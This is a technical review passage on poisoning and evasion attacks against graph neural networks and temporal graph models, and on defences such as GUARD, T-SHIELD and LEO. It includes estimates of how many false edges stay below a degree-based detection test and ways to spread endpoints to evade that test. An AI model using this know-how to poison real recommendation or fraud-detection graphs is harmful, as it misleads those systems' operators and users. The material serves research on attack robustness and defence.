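The clearest test of timing is TIDGA, from *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs* (Budi and Amagasa, 2026). It adapts TD-PGD to poisoning and favours early snapshots, on the theory that an early change has more later steps to pass through. With $T$ snapshots, the weight for snapshot $t$ is

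$$\alpha(t) = \frac{T-t}{T}\, e^{-0.1t}$$

multiplied by a measure of how long that snapshot's edges tend to persist. For 13 snapshots, $\alpha$ is 36 times as large in the first as in the twelfth. The weight changes how fast the attack adjusts its candidates in each snapshot, but doesn't fix how many changes end up there.

Whether this helped depended on the data and the model. On Radoslaw, a small and dense network of company emails, 50 changes lowered the AUC of EvolveGCN-O by 60.1%. TD-PGD lowered it by about 54%, an older gradient attack by 19.3% and random changes by 9.6%. EvolveGCN-O updates the weights of its GCN from one snapshot to the next, so an early change can carry forward through the weights. GC-LSTM keeps its weights fixed and carries forward only the node representations, and the early emphasis slightly weakened the attack on this model.

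Favouring early snapshots does not always help. On Reddit, a larger and sparser network of links between forums, it made the attack less effective against both models. The gradients favoured late changes so strongly that 70% of the changes still fell in late snapshots, over half of them in snapshot 18 of 20.

Budi and Amagasa included random changes and a high-degree rule as baselines, and report that the gradient attacks beat them by 20 to 50 percentage points in every configuration. That can't be right for GC-LSTM on Reddit, where the better gradient attack lowered AUC by only 6.5% in total with 50 changes. The gap is large on Radoslaw, but much of it comes from the attacker knowing the right answers. If the clean AUC there was about 0.74, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, a 60% drop leaves about 0.30, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. At that level the model usually ranks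 wrong answers above right ones, which an attacker can hardly bring about without knowing which are which.

The last column of the LoReTTA table also provides evidence about timing in continuous-time graphs. Deleting edges at the moments when temporal PageRank changed most did more damage to TGN than random deletion on all four datasets. But this result depends heavily on how change is measured. Cosine and Jaccard distance worked, while deletions based on seven other measures did less damage than random deletion on Wikipedia, UCI and MOOC. Pal and colleagues saw the results before highlighting the two measures that worked.

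Li, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, trained an attacker by trial and error against a hidden model. It applies every change to all the snapshots at once, so it doesn't choose when to make each change. SFIA, the attack in *Adversarial attacks against dynamic graph neural networks via node injection* (Jiang and Xia, 2024), does choose a time, using a "period weight" (the abstract's term). It then links new, malicious nodes to targets at "structural fragile" edges. Adding new nodes equal to 1% of the graph's original number lowered MRR by 14.3%. A fragile edge doesn't have to involve low-degree nodes, since the only link between two large communities is fragile even if it joins two hubs. But every false edge starts at a new node with no history, so SFIA always uses one poorly connected endpoint, whatever the target's degree.

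How long a change lasts also depends on whether the attacker designs it to last. *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a lasting attack for attackers who can't see future edges. It uses fake nodes or edges to push the memories of real nodes into a "frozen" state that later interactions barely change, and these nodes then pass the state on to their neighbours. In the earlier rough model of memory, three real interactions were enough to remove most of the effect of a false one, but a frozen memory would not recover that way. Low-centrality attacks are not designed to freeze memories, so the effects of their false edges are more likely to fade.

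### Adding at weak nodes and deleting at central ones

LoReTTA left TGN with an MRR of 20.1 on MOOC by deleting edges between high-degree nodes, while adding edges between low-degree nodes left it at 31.7. Because one attack deletes edges and the other adds them, this comparison doesn't establish that hubs are the main weakness of temporal models or that the low-degree argument was wrong.

Suppose a model averages the values of a node's $k$ neighbours, and the average is $m$. Adding a false neighbour with value $x$ moves the average by

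$$\frac{x-m}{k+1}$$

and deleting a real neighbour with value $x$ moves it by

$$\frac{m-x}{k-1}.$$

Both shifts are larger when $k$ is small, so a single prediction is easier to change at a weakly connected node, whether the attacker adds or deletes an edge. An attacker who adds an edge can choose a neighbour whose $x$ is unlike that of any neighbour the node has had, but an attacker who deletes one must choose from the real neighbours, which usually resemble each other. With ten neighbours whose values lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and average 1, adding a neighbour with value 0 shifts the average by 0.091, while the best possible deletion shifts it by 0.011.

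An attacker therefore has to delete many edges to do much damage, and low-degree nodes have few to delete. A user with one interaction can lose only that one, but an attacker can add several false interactions for the same user. A large deletion budget is spent mostly on high-degree nodes because they have most of the edges and are involved in most of the test predictions. Deleting an edge can also remove the only route between two communities, which is why HIA uses betweenness. In link prediction, deleting an edge removes a correct answer from the training data, whereas adding one introduces a wrong answer.

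Pal and colleagues' simple baselines apply the same low-degree rule to adding and deleting edges, and the results show how much the operation matters. For TGN on UCI, adding edges between low-degree nodes did about as much damage as adding random ones (30.5 against 30.9), but deleting edges between low-degree nodes did much less damage than deleting random ones (29.7 against 21.8).

An experiment refuting the low-degree argument would have to show that adding random edges does as much damage as adding edges between low-degree nodes. The results for TGN come close to showing this for temporal graphs, but none of that evidence comes from LoReTTA or HIA. The argument for deleting edges at hubs similarly depends on a comparison with random deletions, and the results of that comparison vary by dataset.

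A test of HIA on Wikipedia comes closest to comparing additions and deletions directly. TGN's MRR was 52.5 with additions only, 50.9 with deletions only, and 46.3 with both. Neither operation is clearly stronger, and they work better together. But HIA's additions join unlikely pairs, which are not necessarily low-degree or low-PageRank nodes. None of these studies combined deletions at hubs with additions between low-degree nodes, and LoReTTA can't do so because it gives each node back as many interactions as the node lost.

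## Detecting and filtering low-centrality edges

All the damage reported so far assumes that nobody detects and removes the false edges. Low-centrality edges are easier to detect than most, because the attack makes the same small change to many similar nodes.

### The trace in the degrees

Hussain and colleagues expected Structack to leave traces in the graph's node degrees and local clustering coefficients. When the attack adds a link to a node with one neighbour, the node then has two, so the graph has fewer nodes of degree 1. A node's local clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. If a node has two linked neighbours, its coefficient is 1, and adding a third neighbour with no link to either lowers it to 1/3. But the coefficient does not change at nodes with one neighbour, which a low-degree attack targets first. Such a node has no pairs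 of neighbours, so its coefficient is 0 by convention, and it is still 0 after the attack adds a second neighbour with no link to the first.

They checked for both traces with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For each value $x$, the test compares the share of nodes with degree at most $x$ in the original graph with the share in the attacked graph. The statistic $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares across all $x$.

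Suppose ten nodes have degrees 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6. An attacker who targets low-degree nodes adds two edges that pair up the four nodes of degree 1. An attacker who picks nodes at random also adds two edges, one between a node of degree 1 and the node of degree 6, and one between a node of degree 2 and a node of degree 3.

| Degree at most | Original | Low-degree edges | Random edges |
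|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

$D$ is 0.4 for the low-degree edges and 0.1 for the random ones. Both attacks changed the degrees of four nodes, but the low-degree attack moved all four past the same threshold.

With $n$ nodes in each graph, the difference is significant at the 5% level if $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 0.61 for ten nodes, so the test would detect neither attack. For 100 nodes with the same proportions, it is 0.19, and the test would detect the low-degree attack.

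This gives a simple estimate of how many edges Structack can add unnoticed. If $k$ false edges join $2k$ different nodes of degree 1, then $D = 2k/n$, which reaches the significance threshold at $k \approx 0.96\sqrt{n}$. On Cora, which has 2,485 nodes, the threshold is 48 edges, or 0.94% of the real edges.

Hussain and colleagues ran each attack at 13 rates from 0.1% to 20% and reported the highest rate at which neither the degrees nor the clustering coefficients differed significantly. The table shows these rates next to the estimate. The ranges cover the seven best versions of Structack.

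| Dataset | Estimate | Structack | Random | Metattack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1.20% | 1% | 2.5% | 1% | 10% |
| Cora | 0.94% | 0.75–1% | 2.5% | 1% | 7.5% |
| Cora-ML | 0.64% | 0.5–0.75% | 2.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Polblogs | 0.20% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Pubmed | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.5% | – | 0.4% |

On all five datasets, the estimate for the degree and PageRank versions falls between the highest undetected rate and the next rate tested, so the degree test alone is enough to explain when those versions are detected. The betweenness version stays undetected at slightly higher rates on Cora and Cora-ML, probably because some nodes with zero betweenness have two or more neighbours, so fewer nodes pass the same threshold.

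The accuracy results for Structack used a rate of 5%, which is five to seven times its undetected limit on Cora and 25 times its limit on Polblogs. Hussain and colleagues did not report accuracy at the lower rates. If damage is roughly proportional to the number of edges, Structack would lower the GCN's accuracy on Cora by less than one point at its undetected limit, and random edges would lower it by about 1.4 points at theirs. Random edges would also do more damage on Polblogs, but not on Pubmed, where they do almost none. An attacker who has to pass this test might therefore do better with random edges on some graphs.

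### What the test can't do

The test needs a clean copy of the graph, and a defender who has one could compare its edges directly with those of the suspect graph. The test is mainly useful to attackers who want to estimate how visible their attack is.

The test also doesn't suit graphs that grow. Hussain and colleagues point out that comparing a clean graph with an attacked one ignores natural growth, and they suggest using growth models or datasets with timestamps. In a graph the size of the Wikipedia data (9,227 nodes), the test would raise an alarm once about 185 nodes went from one neighbour to two, which ordinary editing could easily cause.

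An attacker can also choose edges to evade the test. Jo and colleagues used PGD on Cora to generate four times as many candidate edges as they needed, then added those that changed the tested statistic least. They did this for four measures, including the two KS tests. The noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack became at most two percentage points less effective. With edges chosen this way, every measure reached significance only at rates above 10%.

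The degree test has an obvious weakness, although it was not tested with Structack in that experiment. If the attacker divides the endpoints equally among nodes of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4, only a quarter of them pass any one threshold, and the limit on Cora rises from 48 edges to about 190, even though all the endpoints still have few neighbours. The clustering test would matter more in this case, because nodes with two or more neighbours have a clustering coefficient to lower.

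### Finding individual edges

A defender usually has only the attacked graph and wants to know which edges to delete. Jo and colleagues compared 12 ways of scoring edges for this purpose, at an attack rate of 10%. The table gives each method's AUC for telling genuine edges from false ones.

| Scoring method | Random, Cora | PGD, Cora | Structack, Cora | Structack, Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
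| Degrees | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Clustering coefficients | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Low-rank approximation | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Feature similarity | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| LEO | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On Cora, Structack's edges are much easier to identify from node degrees than random edges are. Clustering coefficients are barely better than guessing for identifying either kind of edge, as expected if most endpoints had one neighbour.

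Jo and colleagues propose LEO, which combines two GNNs with a measure of node similarity and learns to distinguish the edges in the attacked graph from randomly chosen pairs of unconnected nodes. Some of those edges are false, so LEO leaves the lowest-scoring existing edges out of each round of training. It was the best method against Structack on all five graphs where the attack could run.

A detector with a high AUC can still flag more genuine edges than false ones, because genuine edges far outnumber false ones. Cora has 5,278 genuine edges, so an attack that adds 10% more creates 527 false ones. A detector with an AUC of 0.88 could catch 80% of the false edges and wrongly flag 20% of the genuine ones. Deleting every flagged edge would then remove about 420 false edges and 1,060 genuine ones.

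Mistakenly deleting genuine edges would affect low-degree nodes most. If each genuine edge has a 20% chance of deletion, a node with one neighbour has a 20% chance of losing its whole neighbourhood, compared with 0.03% for a node with five. A filter based on degree is even worse because it mostly flags edges at poorly connected nodes. When a node loses all its edges, the model has to classify it from its own features. In the original experiments on Cora, this worked much less well than using the citation links.

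### Defences for static graphs

GUARD, the defence from Li and colleagues, tries to avoid this cost. It builds on their finding that gradient-based attacks use the same few endpoints again and again. GUARD gives each node $v$ the score

$$I(v) = \frac{1}{d_v^{\alpha}} \Big( \max_c s_{v,c} - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{u \in S} s_{v,y_u} \Big)$$

where $s_{v,c}$ is the score that $v$'s features give to class $c$, and $S$ is a set of labelled nodes with classes $y_u$. A high score means that $v$ has few neighbours and strongly favours one class. The nodes with the highest scores (200 on Cora, 500 on PubMed) become "anchor nodes". To classify a node, the defender first deletes its edges to anchor nodes.

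The derivation gives $\alpha = 0.5$, but Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$, which worked best on Cora and Reddit. GUARD therefore relies on low degree much more heavily than the derivation implies. A node of degree 1 gets 16 times the weight of a node of degree 4, rather than twice the weight.

They compared GUARD with four other filters. Two work like GUARD but choose the anchor nodes more simply, either at random or by lowest degree. The Jaccard filter deletes edges between nodes that have almost no features in common. The low-rank filter rebuilds the table of edges from its 50 strongest patterns. These are the accuracies of a GCN on Cora, with the attacked figures measured on 1,000 target nodes:

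| Defence | No attack | SGA | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 13.8% | 7.9% |
| Random nodes | 82.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Lowest-degree nodes | 82.7% | 38.7% | 22.6% |
| Jaccard | 81.6% | 30.1% | 35.4% |
| Low-rank | 77.8% | 69.5% | 65.2% |
| GUARD | 82.7% | 81.7% | 56.4% |

GUARD does not reduce average accuracy on the clean graph, because anchor nodes have few genuine edges. The defender can also still use an anchor node's neighbours to classify it. For example, if paper E is an anchor node whose only neighbour is D, the defender ignores E when classifying D but still uses D when classifying E. A node loses all its neighbours only if they are all anchor nodes.

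These were targeted attacks on a model that had already finished training, so the results don't apply to Structack. At a 5% rate on Cora, Structack gives one false edge to each of 506 papers. GUARD removes a paper's false edge only if the paper at the other end is an anchor node. With 200 anchor nodes, it could remove the false edge for at most 200 of the 506 papers, even if Structack had attached a false edge to every anchor node. A defender could choose more anchor nodes, but would then delete more genuine edges.

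Similarity filters don't depend on degree. They work when the false neighbour has unusual features and genuine neighbours resemble each other, which is why feature similarity did so poorly on Chameleon. They could protect low-degree nodes on citation networks if the text features are good enough to identify a node's one genuine neighbour.

Low-rank approximation also depends on degree, though less directly. It writes the table of edges as a sum of patterns and keeps the strongest ones. A hub with 50 neighbours that have no other links forms a pattern of strength $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$, while a single edge between two otherwise unconnected nodes has strength 1. The approximation therefore keeps the hub and discards the single edge. Most false edges between low-degree nodes resemble the single edge, but so do many genuine links at the periphery of a network. This probably accounts for some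 of the five points of accuracy that the low-rank filter lost on the clean graph. The method also needs a lot of computing resources, and it ran out of memory on PubMed.

A defender could instead change how the model weights neighbours. Hussain and colleagues suggest that other degree normalisations might require a different attack, but averaging over neighbours wouldn't help. A false edge between two nodes that had one neighbour each gets a weight of 1/3 under both averaging and the original normalisation. Giving more weight to a node's own features would help. If each node counts itself four times instead of once, the false edge's weight falls to 1/6. But the weight of genuine neighbours falls by a similar proportion, and low-degree nodes again lose the most information.

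Using the median avoids this trade-off when a node has one genuine neighbour, one false neighbour, and a value similar to the genuine neighbour's. The median of the three nodes' values is then close to the two similar ones, however extreme the false neighbour's is. Li and colleagues tested MedianGCN, which uses the median, against SGA on Cora. Its accuracy was 34.9%, well above the GCN's 13.8% but far below GUARD's. However, SGA could add as many edges as the target had neighbours, while Structack usually adds just one.

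### T-SHIELD

On a temporal graph, the same edge may be normal at one time and suspicious at another. T-SHIELD, which Lee and colleagues published together with T-SPEAR, therefore judges each edge at the time it occurs. It has two parts:

1. During training, the model estimates the probability of each edge in the data and drops edges below a threshold. The threshold starts low, because an untrained model's estimates are unreliable, and rises as training continues. On Wikipedia, it rises from 0.6 to 0.9.
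2. An extra term in the loss rewards the model for keeping a node's representation similar from one interaction to the next. The term's weight is $e^{-0.01\,\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between the two interactions.

If $\Delta t$ is in seconds, like the timestamps in the datasets, the weight falls to 0.0025 after ten minutes. The second part would then have almost no effect for users who interact once a day, and these users are among the most likely victims of a low-degree attack.

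Lee and colleagues tested T-SHIELD with TGN as the underlying model. These are the MRRs, multiplied by 100, at a perturbation rate of 30%:

| Dataset | Clean | Random edges | Random edges, T-SHIELD | T-SPEAR | T-SPEAR, T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 66.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 48.2 | 53.9 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 42.5 | 44.6 | 41.6 | 45.4 |

T-SHIELD raised the MRR by an average of 11.2% under T-SPEAR and 5.3% under random edges, across these datasets and three perturbation rates. Nearly all of this gain came from dropping edges, since the gains without the smoothness term were 11.0% and 5.1%. The abstract describes the 11.2% as a maximum, but the gain on Wikipedia in the table is 27%.

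Lee and colleagues also adapted two defences for static graphs. One weighted each edge in the loss by a low-rank approximation, and the other dropped edges between nodes with dissimilar representations. Neither raised or lowered the average MRR by much more than 2%. Similarity is a poor way to identify adversarial edges on Wikipedia and MOOC, because a user need not resemble a page or course unit.

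On UCI, T-SHIELD raised the MRR slightly above its clean value, yet its AUC for telling genuine edges from random false ones was 0.53, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 on Wikipedia. The gain on UCI therefore can't come mainly from finding the false edges. Training on fewer or more predictable edges may help the model there even without an attack. Lee and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on data poisoned by the same two attacks, so a defender facing an unknown attack might do worse.

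"Spear and Shield" does not report results for T-SHIELD against STRUCT-D or STRUCT-PR. T-SPEAR is a favourable test for T-SHIELD, because it adds the edges to which a TGN assigns the lowest probability, and T-SHIELD drops edges on almost the same basis. Attacks that link low-degree nodes do not select edges this way. On Wikipedia, T-SHIELD detected random edges nearly as well as T-SPEAR's, so it would probably detect many low-degree edges too. Bitcoin-OTC is less promising, because low-centrality edges had their largest advantage over random ones there and T-SHIELD's average gain was only 1.9%.

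T-SHIELD could considerably harm genuine newcomers. When someone makes a first edit, the model has no data about that person and is unlikely to give the edit a probability of 0.9, so T-SHIELD may drop it. If this happens to most first edits, the model has few examples of newcomers' behavior to learn from and will give the next newcomer's edits low probabilities as well.

### Tests of temporal defences against LoReTTA

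Pal and colleagues tested T-SHIELD and the two adapted static defences against LoReTTA, which replaces real edges with false ones. The table shows TGN's MRR under the version of LoReTTA that deletes edges between high-degree nodes.

| Defence | Wikipedia | UCI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 17.5 |
| Low-rank weighting | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| Similarity filter | 27.6 | 8.1 |
| T-SHIELD | 10.3 | 6.0 |

On Wikipedia, T-SHIELD lowered the MRR far more than the attack did, and on UCI it lowered the MRR by a further 11.5 points. Low-rank weighting also lowered the MRR further on Wikipedia, but on UCI it recovered about 60% of the MRR lost to the attack.

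Pal and colleagues say the filters failed because only about 30% of the edges they removed were false. If LoReTTA had replaced 30% of the training edges, a filter that deleted edges at random would do equally well. But the table's caption instead describes these figures as the percentage of false edges that were removed. On either reading, the figures don't show how many edges the filters deleted in total. An MRR of 10 on Wikipedia is close to the 5 expected from random ordering, so T-SHIELD must have either deleted many genuine edges or used thresholds that didn't suit the poisoned data.

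A filter also can't restore the edges that LoReTTA deleted, whereas low-centrality attacks only add edges, so a perfect filter would undo them. T-SHIELD's failure against LoReTTA is a reason to distrust its thresholds on new attacks, but it isn't evidence that the method would fail against low-degree edges.

Pal and colleagues also ran four anomaly detectors for edge streams: MIDAS, F-FADE, AnoEdge-L and AnoEdge-G. Each scores every edge by how unusual it is. The researchers chose the cut-off with Youden's method, which maximises the share of false edges flagged minus the share of genuine edges flagged. A real defender couldn't do this without knowing which edges were false.

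No detector had both precision (the share of flagged edges that were false) and recall (the share of false edges flagged) above 0.7. Pal and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that LoReTTA is practically undetectable. On Wikipedia, F-FADE flagged between 15% and 30% of the false edges with a precision of 1.00, so a defender could delete the flagged edges and lose almost no real edges. On UCI, AnoEdge-G caught 84% of the false edges from one version of LoReTTA with a precision of 0.65.

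LoReTTA keeps each node's number of interactions about the same, so it avoids the change in interaction counts that a low-degree attack causes. The same detectors might find edges added between low-degree nodes more easily than LoReTTA's edges, especially if one new user receives several in a short time.

In 2025, Jeon and colleagues called for defences that use both structure and timing. For low-degree edges, one such check would compare how quickly new users gain neighbours with how quickly earlier users did at the same stage. Ordinary growth would then cause fewer false alarms than in the KS test, and the defender wouldn't need a clean copy of the current graph.
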